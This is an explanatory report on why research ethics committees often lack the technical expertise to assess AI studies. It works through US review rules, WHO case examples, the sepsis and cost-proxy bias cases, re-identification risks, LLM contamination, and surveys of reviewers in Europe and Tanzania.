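# Why research ethics committees often lack the technical expertise to assess AI research, and the proposed remedies

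## What is a research ethics committee, and who must sit on it?

A research ethics committee (REC) reviews research on people before it starts and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Most committees belong to a hospital, a university or a health system, and many of their members are volunteers. In the United States they are called institutional review boards (IRBs). Committees now receive studies that build, use or test artificial intelligence. Critics say that members often know too little about data and models to find the risks in such a study or tell whether its method can answer its question.

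Research ethics review grew out of abusive experiments on people. Doctors in Nazi concentration camps experimented on prisoners, many of whom died. In Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service tracked untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men from 1932 to 1972. It misled them about their illness and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made board review a condition of federal health funding. Some committees are older than the Act. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute dates their power to reject a proposal to the 1960s and notes that institutions generally set them up for biomedical research. The law still reflects that origin. *EthicAlly* (2025) reports that most jurisdictions legally require ethics review of biomedical studies, while the rules for social science vary considerably.

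The main international standard is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, last revised in October 2024. It requires researchers to submit their plan to an independent committee. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) lists what the new version requires of such a committee: enough independence to resist undue influence, sufficient resources, at least one member of the public, familiarity with local circumstances, and "adequate education, training, qualifications, and diversity" among members and staff. The Declaration does not specify what kind of research this expertise must be adequate for.

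### From submission to decision

A real protocol, described in the World Health Organization (WHO) report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), helps illustrate the US procedure. The researchers hoped to detect depression and suicidal thoughts from the voices of 25 adolescents, aged 13 to 18, in treatment at a psychiatric clinic. Each would read a neutral text aloud, recite about twenty sentences, talk with an interviewer for two minutes and describe their day. A company would then apply machine learning, software that finds patterns in examples, to segments of sound a few dozen milliseconds long. Suppose a US university proposed this study with money from the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

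The money brings the study under the Common Rule, a regulation that HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991 and thoroughly revised in 2017. A company that pays for its own research may fall outside it. The current text is *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The university must first decide whether the project is research, which means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A study that tests a hypothesis about voices and depression plainly qualifies. A hospital that adjusts a purchased program for use on its own wards may not be doing research in this sense, in which case no board has to review the work.

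The research must also involve human subjects. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the investigator either gains information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information, meaning that the investigator can readily find out whose it is. These teenagers count because an interviewer talks to them. A team working only from an archive of anonymous medical records might have no human subjects. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, notes in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that the rule does not cover research on non-identifiable data.

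Some research with human subjects is exempt from full committee review. The rule has eight categories of exempt research, which include many interviews and surveys, brief and harmless behavioural experiments with adults, and the reuse of existing records if the researcher notes down nothing that identifies anyone. The voice study is not exempt, because for children the interview exemption covers only educational tests and the observation of public behaviour. With adult volunteers it might have been, depending partly on whether anyone could recognise a speaker from a recording, and WHO holds that voice samples cannot be de-identified at all. A technical judgement made before any committee meets can therefore determine how much review a study gets.

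Studies that are not exempt go to expedited or full review. In expedited review, the chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, can decide without a meeting. This route is for minor changes to approved studies and for types of research on an HHS list, provided the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it. Although reading aloud is hardly dangerous, these subjects are minors in psychiatric care and the study concerns suicide, so a careful chair would probably send it to the full board. For the board to approve a study, a majority of its members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

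To approve a study, the board must find that it is soundly designed and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk. The risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits for the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge gained, but the board should not consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. Researchers must select subjects fairly, obtain and document consent unless the board waives this, and, where appropriate, monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. Minors need additional safeguards.

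Some of this depends on the study's method. If 25 voices are too few to show anything, the study will yield little knowledge, and even a small risk becomes hard to justify. The committee in WHO's account asked good questions about who would own the diagnostic tool, what would happen to the recordings after training, who could access them, and whether the algorithm would retain data that might identify a participant. WHO mentions sample size, scientific validity and whether the results would hold outside the study group only in its list of further points the committee could have discussed.

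Boards reviewing other kinds of research do not always work through all the criteria either. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 boards at 10 large medical institutions. The boards requested changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews but did not compare risks with benefits in half of them. They did not address ways of reducing risk in 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk. It was not uncommon, however, for boards to criticize the research design.

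A board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has not. The board must review approved studies at least once a year if they originally went to a full meeting. This yearly review is no longer required once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise, but much of the risk in an AI study may lie in that analysis.

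When several US institutions join a study under the Common Rule, one board normally decides for all of them, so every site relies on that board's expertise. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has parallel rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, plans to require the same, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). HHS has also announced roundtables on IRB reform as part of an effort, begun in June 2026, to speed up clinical trials.

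### Who must be a member

Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly non-scientific ones. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative affiliated with it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in reviewing it, except to give information that the board requests.

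The rule's wording on expertise is loose. The board must be "sufficiently qualified through the experience and expertise of its members", and their backgrounds should suit the research that the institution commonly conducts. The board must include people who know the law, the institution's own policies and the standards of professional conduct. If it regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups, such as children or prisoners, it must consider including someone with experience of them. The rule names no scientific field. The board may invite outside experts, who cannot vote, when its members lack the necessary knowledge, but it is not required to, and the members must first notice that they need help.

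*Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, from the IRB office of the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, calls the regulation "arguably somewhat non-specific." It notes that a meeting needs a majority of the members and a non-scientist, and that even the chair can be absent.

The official definition of a scientist is also narrower than the everyday one. HHS guidelines, which St. Olaf College reproduces for its own board, define scientists as members whose training and occupation incline them to view research from the standpoint of a biomedical or behavioural discipline. Members who view it from outside those disciplines count as non-scientists. Read literally, this would let a computer science professor serve as the board's non-scientist member.

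A board can meet every requirement of section 46.107 without a member from a computer science or statistics department. In 2021, Ohio State University thanked the members of its three boards by name and department. The nearly seventy chairs, vice chairs and affiliated members included oncologists, nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and communication scholars, but nobody from a department of computer science or statistics. Departments are only a rough guide to expertise, since a psychologist may well build models for a living, and one university is little evidence about the rest.

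No general rule requires a committee to include an AI specialist, including the Common Rule and the FDA's parallel rule, both of which are in the eCFR and set a minimum of five members. The Declaration of Helsinki asks only for adequate qualifications. In October 2022, HHS's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, approved *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, but its recommendations do not bind boards. WHO comes closest to a requirement by suggesting that committees include "members familiar with AI-specific ethics questions". This is also only advice, and members familiar with the ethics of AI may still be unable to check a model.

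### What counts as AI research

WHO divides AI research on health into three categories. In the first, researchers use AI to analyse data. In WHO's example, they train a model to recognise breast cancer using a large collection of mammograms, then compare its accuracy with that of physicians on a second collection. The images already exist, so the researchers may never deal with a patient. In the second category, researchers use AI as a tool to study something else. A chatbot may obtain participants' consent, for instance, or collect their answers. In the third, they study the AI system itself, as with the voice test for depression. The categories can overlap, since the voice study also involved training an algorithm on data. WHO's categories cover only health research, but social scientists do work of all three kinds, and the term AI research includes theirs.

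Countries treat the first category differently. If the mammograms carry no identifying details, the study falls outside the Common Rule. According to WHO, British researchers likewise need no ethics approval to use anonymised health data under an agreement, or to use social media or location data. Swiss law and the European Union's research ethics legislation do not require committee review of research on anonymised data either. The Indian Council of Medical Research is stricter. It requires ethics review when researchers use health datasets or reuse medical records, and in 2023 it published guidelines on AI with a review procedure and a checklist for committees. An Indian committee may therefore have to review a mammogram study that might not need review in the United States or Britain.

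The American position could change. The Congressional Research Service says policymakers may consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse identifiable information to develop AI. It also reports concern that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous data. For the third category, WHO firmly holds that research testing the tool on human participants should go to a committee, at least where the tool is meant for direct use on people or is intended to influence their behaviour.

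### How the complaint took its usual form

Writers on big data had already raised the problem. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, a review of earlier documents, found several noting that boards often consist of lawyers, physicians, nurses and laypeople, who have rarely had formal training in computer or data science. The remedies in those documents were extra training and, where necessary, data scientists on the board.

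The usual reference for AI is *Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2021). Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, described its origin in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Companies such as Facebook and Google's DeepMind were developing their own review boards, which copied some features of the university model and left out others, and Friesen and colleagues held a workshop on the subject. Their article observes that people who want oversight of health AI are turning to the IRB because it is familiar, then examines where the model came from and how well it works in universities and industry.

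Besides a lack of AI knowledge, *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* identifies several problems with research ethics committees that are not specific to AI: inconsistent decisions within and between committees, a lack of transparency, poor representation of participants and the public, insufficient training, and no measure of whether the committees are effective.

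*Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020), which drew on the article before a journal had published it, reduces the argument to two problems. Committees that review biomedical and social research involving AI "often lack the requisite technical expertise", and ethics committees funded by companies may have a conflict of interest. The paper mentions three possible remedies: recruiting data scientists to committees, giving members specialist training, and making company committees more transparent and accountable. It favours training the researchers, so that AI projects are ethical by design and less depends on committees.

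In the interview, Friesen emphasised two other reforms that the article recommends, neither of which would add a data scientist to a committee. The first is that risk and uncertainty should trigger review, rather than whether a project counts as research. Friesen conceded that regulators would have to make this change, since individual boards cannot. The second is that board members should have clear authority over approval and make their decisions transparently. Friesen thought this especially relevant to the new company boards, many of them "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view".

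Others have since repeated the point about expertise. In *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, extended it to both academic and corporate committees, and listed a lack of resources, expertise and training first among six challenges. WHO says more cautiously that committees "may not always have in-house expertise".

However, an expert quoted in *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials* maintains that most IRBs have the expertise they need for AI protocols, provided that the research team explains the tool properly, and that a board can call in a consultant if necessary. Most of the AI researchers discussed in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* acknowledged that committees lack proficiency in AI, but many still thought review was straightforward because their projects raised the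 same ethical issues as any other work with big data. Much of this disagreement is about how much a reviewer needs to understand.

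## What must a reviewer understand to judge an AI study?

A reviewer doesn't need to know how to build a model or explain how it reaches its results. WHO holds that a committee can make an ethical judgement without understanding the algorithm itself, and points out that researchers test many medicines and vaccines whose workings nobody can fully explain. But reviewers of drug trials know to ask who takes part, what the researchers measure and what they compare the drug with. The technical expertise needed to review AI studies is mostly the same kind of knowledge, applied to data and models.

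Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, told Relias Media that boards have long dealt with drug and device companies, but that many of the risks of AI products may be hidden inside a "black box", and board members may not know what to ask about it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* lists six questions for doctors: whose data the developers used to train the tool, how they tested it, how well it performed and how common the condition was in the test, which cases it gets wrong, whether it works equally well for different groups, and what it is for. An ethics committee must also ask whether anyone could identify the people in the data, and whether those people can still withdraw after training.

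### Where the data came from

Developers build a machine-learning model from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build one that reads X-rays, they collect thousands of images, label each with a diagnosis, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. Faults in the examples usually end up in the model. Models that detect skin diseases often do worse on dark skin and uncommon conditions, according to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, because their developers used mostly images of fair skin and common diseases. Health data also tend to come from ordinary care or earlier studies with other goals. A reviewer therefore asks who is in the data, who is missing, who attached the labels, and why the data were first collected.

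A data set's origin also matters for consent. WHO suggests that when researchers acquire a data set, a committee may require proof of where it came from. It cites a 2023 report on companies that trade in personal data, one of which charged $275 for 5,000 aggregated counts of mental health records.

### What the model predicts

A model's target, the quantity it predicts, may differ from what its users want to know. The best-known example comes from US health-system programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. A commercial algorithm scores patients, and those at or above the 97th percentile qualify automatically. Doctors decide about those between the 55th and the 97th.

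In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

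The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Sicker people do cost more, so the choice looked reasonable. But Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The researchers' test for bias fits in one line. If R is the score and Y an outcome, the score is unbiased between the two groups when

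E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, when the average outcome at any given score is the same for both. With cost as Y, this roughly held, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains. With illness as Y, it failed. A developer who reported only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have given a true and reassuring answer.

To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, Chicago Booth reports, and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted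 health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% by one measure.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that ethics and compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit the algorithm. This is conjecture. As Jackson noted, no IRB reviewed the algorithm because hospitals used it to manage care. The case is therefore not evidence that an ethics committee overlooked anything.

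A single question about a study can require several kinds of knowledge. Anyone can ask what a score predicts, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a similar question for developers. Understanding why cost is a poor substitute for need requires knowing how patients get care or fail to get it, and a nurse or community member may know more about that than a data scientist. Checking whether cost is a biased measure takes statistics, but not necessarily much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that can identify the less biased prediction target from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. A committee could reasonably ask for such a check before a study begins.

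### How often the model is right

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, added a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, using data from about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main figures.

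Three of them are enough to work out the rest:

- Prevalence is the share of stays in which the patient had sepsis. It was 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model gave an alert. It was 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model gave no alert. It was 83%.

Out of 1,000 hospital stays, 66 involve sepsis and 934 do not. The model alerts for 22 of the 66 (33%) and misses the other 44. It also gives false alarms for 159 of the 934 (17%).

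| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of 181 alerts, 22 are correct. This share, 12%, is the positive predictive value. Staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who do not have sepsis, is 775 out of 819, or 95%. This is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who do not have sepsis, so a doctor learns very little from the absence of an alert.

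Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model is right about 22 + 775 = 797 stays, or 80%. A program that never gave an alert would be right about 934 stays, but it would be useless. If an application for a study of a rare condition reports only accuracy, the reviewer should ask for the other figures.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran in a hospital where only 2% of stays involved sepsis, then in every 1,000 stays it would detect about 7 of the 20 cases and raise 167 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Early studies often test a model on a group with many sick people, so they can report a higher value than the model would achieve on ordinary wards.

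The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier data.

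Epic contested the study, telling Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures. The threshold was within the range Epic itself suggested. A higher one would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have reduced missed cases, which were already two in three. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC. The model's first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so tuning presumably meant little more than choosing a threshold.

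The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. A doctor who already suspected sepsis could therefore raise the score by treating it, and the model would look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

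Epic defended the model by telling TechTarget that it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers cited the same patients as evidence of failure, because they made up only 7% of those with sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, that is about five patients helped for 181 alerts. Once somebody has worked out those numbers, a lay member can judge as well as a statistician whether helping five patients justifies 181 alerts.

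Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Even at the best site, about three in four alerts were false. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

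These figures count each visit once, although the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. The model does worse when each score is counted separately, with only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold followed by sepsis within four hours. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a reviewer needs to know which one the researchers used, because the second is closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert experiences.

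None of this shows whether patients benefit, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. WHO describes a randomised trial in which an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but mortality and length of stay did not change.

### Where and for whom it fails

A model that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several independent tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than a coin toss. This is why reviewers ask about external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the places where the developers got their data. One such test offers reassurance only about similar places.

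The second version's performance also varied by site. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient who scored 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Wong and colleagues found that the model performed worse at the two sites made up only of large specialist hospitals, where cases are more complicated and sepsis more often begins after admission. They found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

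Reviewers need to give the same attention to the patients a test leaves out. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues report the exclusion, but a reader who looked only at the headline sensitivity would miss it.

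### Whether people can be identified, and whether they can withdraw

Removing the name from a medical image does not always make it anonymous. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), researchers trained a system to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. Using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, the system classified 95.55% of pairs correctly, with an AUC of 0.994. It cannot supply a name, but anyone who has a named X-ray of a patient could use it to look for that patient in the public collection and read whatever else is recorded there about them.

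WHO describes a New Zealand project in which a clinical researcher, with a university committee's approval, received chest X-rays from a public health service, de-identified them, and made them available to researchers worldwide under a data agreement. A later project showed that individual X-rays in this and other data sets could be linked. The platforms hosting the collection were then asked to take it down. To foresee this problem, a reviewer would have to know that a ribcage can help identify a person, much as a fingerprint does, and ask what other data a user might combine with the images. WHO doubts that committees are always equipped to assess this risk.

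Withdrawal is simpler, but easy to get wrong. Consent forms commonly promise that participants may leave a study at any time, and many people will take this to mean that the researchers will delete their data. Researchers can delete a file, but once they have trained a model on it, its influence is spread across the model's internal numbers, with no separate entry to remove. WHO states that data supplied to generative AI, which produces text or images, cannot be erased, and says researchers may need to tell participants this before they agree to take part.

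Much depends on whether the study trains a model. A team that uses a finished model to summarise interviews may add no data to the model, unless the company that runs it keeps the transcripts to improve its product. A reviewer should therefore find out whether anyone will train a model on the data, how late a participant can withdraw, and who keeps the model afterwards. This takes little technical knowledge, but a committee without it may approve a promise about withdrawal that the researchers cannot keep.

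### Further questions about language models

A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to answer questions and write in ordinary language, raises all the questions above and some of its own. The first is prompt sensitivity, which means that the answer can change with the wording of the request, or prompt. A result that seems to describe the model may instead reflect how someone worded the prompt, and WHO adds that an apparent bias can arise in the same way. In a careful protocol, researchers fix the prompts in advance, test several versions of each, and record exactly which model they used.

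A second difficulty is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the model's training data. A high score then shows memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them contaminated. Contamination raised scores by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject only indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 in law and in ethics.

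A drop of this kind does not prove that a model had memorised the answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that models also did worse on altered questions, but it found too little contamination to account for the drops. Some models may do worse simply because the wording is unfamiliar. Under either explanation, exam results may overstate how well a model will perform in a study where patients describe symptoms in their own words.

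Researchers can test for contamination more directly. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes two such tests for 2,576 medical questions. One withholds the answer choices, and the other withholds part of the question to see whether the model can reconstruct it. A model that can complete a question from a fragment has probably seen it before. A reviewer needs only to know that these tests exist and to ask whether the researchers ran them.

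LLMs also hallucinate, meaning that they invent answers, including references to articles that do not exist, and write them as fluently as true ones. WHO wants committees to consider whether a known tendency to make serious errors is acceptable in the study at hand, and suggests that participants may need to be told the expected error rate. That rate should be measured on the same model and task, because companies often replace their models and a rate from an older one soon means little. The risk also depends on who sees the answer first. If a chatbot advises patients directly, a false answer reaches someone who may be unable to recognise it. If it drafts summaries for a researcher, the researcher can compare them with the originals, but people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. This tendency, which WHO calls automation bias, makes human checking a weaker safeguard.

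### What committees have asked

WHO's report describes how committees handled actual proposals and, for two of the proposals, lists questions the committee could have raised. One of the two was for the study of 25 adolescents' voices. The committee's most technical question about it was whether the algorithm would retain identifying data.

The other proposal was for a model to identify bacteria and fungi under the microscope. A university department had built up 25,000 de-identified images for teaching, and the researchers wanted to train a model on them and test it in clinics. The committee asked how the team would make sure nobody used the tool to assess patients during the research, and what safety standards its later use would require. The table lists most of the questions WHO adds and the knowledge each would have required.

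| Study | Question the committee could also have asked | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Is the sample large enough, and would the results hold for other people? | Basic statistics |
| Voices | What evidence is there for the hypothesis? | Psychiatry or speech research |
| Voices | How will the team protect consent among adolescents in psychiatric care, and do they understand the tool? | None beyond ordinary committee experience |
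| Microorganisms | Will the tool work for all groups of patients? | How training data limit a model |
| Microorganisms | How will staff confirm a diagnosis and avoid relying on the tool too much? | Laboratory practice, some knowledge of automation bias |
| Microorganisms | How will the university sell the test and keep it accessible? | None beyond ordinary committee experience |

Suppose the voice tool recognised depression in 20 of the 25 participants, or 80%. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, would run from about 61% to 91%.

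WHO's list leaves out a more basic problem. All 25 participants had a diagnosis of depression or a related disorder, and WHO's description mentions no comparison group. Without the voices of healthy adolescents, nobody can calculate the tool's specificity or the share of its positive results that would be correct. A program that labeled every voice depressed would get all 25 right. The study might still show whether voices vary with symptom severity, but it could not establish that the tool detects depression. Anyone used to reviewing diagnostic tests would notice this, even without a background in AI.

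A reviewer needs more specialised experience to spot another possible flaw. The company planned to analyse segments lasting a few dozen milliseconds, so each teenager would supply many segments, and 25 people could look like a very large data set. If segments from the same person ended up in both the training data and the test data, the model could score well by recognising the speaker rather than the illness. Keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set prevents this. The microorganism study would need the same precaution if the department had photographed some samples several times. Its images also came from a teaching collection, and teachers tend to choose clear, typical examples, whereas staff in a working laboratory encounter blurred and ambiguous ones. The planned test in clinics might have exposed that weakness.

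A third proposal involved 400 dead people whose bodies were due for autopsy. The researchers wanted to predict faces from DNA, partly for forensic work, and to check the model on living donors. The committee asked whether there were ethical or legal barriers to using material from the dead, what the algorithm might later do, and whether anyone planned to sell it. WHO adds no further questions here, but elsewhere it warns that a genome may be impossible to de-identify completely, because relatives share parts of it. The living relatives of the 400 therefore had a stake in how the university stored and shared the data. A geneticist with no knowledge of AI could have told the committee this.

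## How large is the gap in expertise, and how is it known?

Almost all the evidence about the gap comes from questioning committee members, committee staff, and scientists who apply for approval. Many of them say that committees know too little about AI, or about computing in general. These are opinions about competence, and no published study seems to have counted the risks that committees miss when they review AI research.

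### Surveys of ethics experts in Europe

The most detailed figures come from Europe. *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 187 people who assess the ethics of research, conducted between February and April 2024. Of these, 108 sat on a REC. Others reviewed projects for the European Union or advised committees from outside, and some had more than one of these roles. Two-thirds assessed projects on AI in health, and half had more than six years' experience. The researchers sent the survey out through four European networks and their own contacts, so the number of recipients, and therefore the response rate, is unknown.

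Respondents could choose several answers to a question about what hinders ethical oversight of new technologies. For AI in health, the most common answer was a lack of scientific or technical understanding, which 59% chose. Fewer people chose each obstacle for human gene editing, which is also new and technically difficult. The ranges in the table cover two kinds of gene editing, one of which makes changes that children can inherit.

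| Obstacle to oversight | AI in health | Human gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of scientific or technical understanding | 59% | 33–38% |
| Lack of specific guidelines | 46% | 33–38% |
| Lack of ethics expertise | 44% | 30–31% |
| Lack of training | 41% | 29–34% |

This suggests that AI gives reviewers more trouble than new science in general does, but the comparison is rough. For non-heritable gene editing, 47 people named technical understanding as an obstacle, but only 39 said they assessed such projects, so some were evidently commenting on reviews they did not do themselves.

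Respondents were more positive about their own abilities. About 105 people rated their competence to review health AI on a five-point scale. On consent, 72% felt competent, as did about 60% on data protection and privacy. The share who rated themselves incompetent was 12% on who is responsible for the consequences of an AI system, 16% on justice and fairness, 18% on transparency, and 21% on bias.

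Three in five respondents see a lack of technical understanding as an obstacle, but only one in five say they cannot assess bias. Both figures could be accurate, because the first question was about the whole field and the second was about the respondent's own ability. Respondents may also think their colleagues know less than they do, and those unsure of their own competence could have chosen the middle of the scale.

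The order of the answers is plausible. Members feel surest about consent, which committees have always dealt with, and least sure about bias, which takes some statistics to assess. But their confidence about consent may be misplaced. A member who has approved hundreds of ordinary consent forms may not think to ask whether participants can still withdraw once the researchers have trained a model on their data.

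Lukaševičienė and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessment may not match real expertise. They also suspect that people who know less about new technology were less likely to respond, in which case the true gap is larger than the survey suggests. But the survey could just as well overstate the gap, since people who think review is failing have more reason to respond.

*Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics* (Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey on training from the same EU-funded project, irecs. The survey received 261 responses in November and December 2022, 147 of them from committee members, and its response rate is also unknown. AI ranked high among the technologies for which respondents saw a need for training and other resources. This demand is weaker evidence of a gap in expertise than a measured lack of knowledge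 would be, because well-informed members may also want more training.

Of 220 people who answered a question about the kind of training they wanted, 111 preferred to learn about a technology applied in a broad area, such as AI in health care. Only 23 wanted training on a specific technology, such as machine learning, and nobody chose a specific application, such as machine learning for diagnosing cancer. Stahl and colleagues suggest that this preference may reflect how general the ethical issues are. They question whether new technologies raise fundamentally new issues, and point out that those discussed about ChatGPT were all predictable from earlier information technology.

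This is a reasonable argument against teaching every reviewer the details of every technique, but it is less convincing as an argument that reviewers need no technical knowledge. A reviewer may know that models can be biased and still not know whether the model in a particular protocol is biased. The survey also opened about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers accept that the answers might be different today.

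The two surveys should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Both went out through the European networks of research ethics committees and of research managers, so some people may have answered both. Both also came from a project set up to train committees, so people who wanted training may have been more likely to respond.

### Tanzania, the United States and South Africa

Outside Europe, the most direct evidence comes from Tanzania. The country has 17 registered health research ethics committees, fewer than ten of which consistently work at full capacity. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) is based on interviews with 15 members and the 10 heads of the secretariats at ten of these committees, conducted between October 2023 and June 2024. The researchers chose people with direct experience of ethics review and,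 where access was difficult, interviewed whoever was available. They had planned 30 interviews but stopped at 25, when new ones no longer added anything. A study of this kind can show what problems exist, but not how common they are.

The interviewees described written procedures that do not mention AI and training that deals mostly with clinical trials. One head of a secretariat said that the staff could check whether forms were complete but could not assess an algorithm for fairness or bias. Another said that the committee often relied on outside reviewers and that coordinating them took extra work. Of the 15 members interviewed, one was an information technologist. The others included five doctors, three lawyers and two pharmacists.

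Haule and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a lack of technical expertise in AI rather than a lack of general experience. Their evidence for this is thin because the quotations about missing AI skills and training all come from the heads of secretariats, who administer reviews, rather than from the members who judge the protocols. One member said that the committee's mix of priests, social workers, scientists, pharmacists, nurses and doctors allowed it to consider the implications of AI studies comprehensively. That member may have been overconfident, or may have been thinking of the social questions, for which such a mix is well suited. The article also prints several quotations in two versions, so their exact wording is uncertain, although the meaning is the same.

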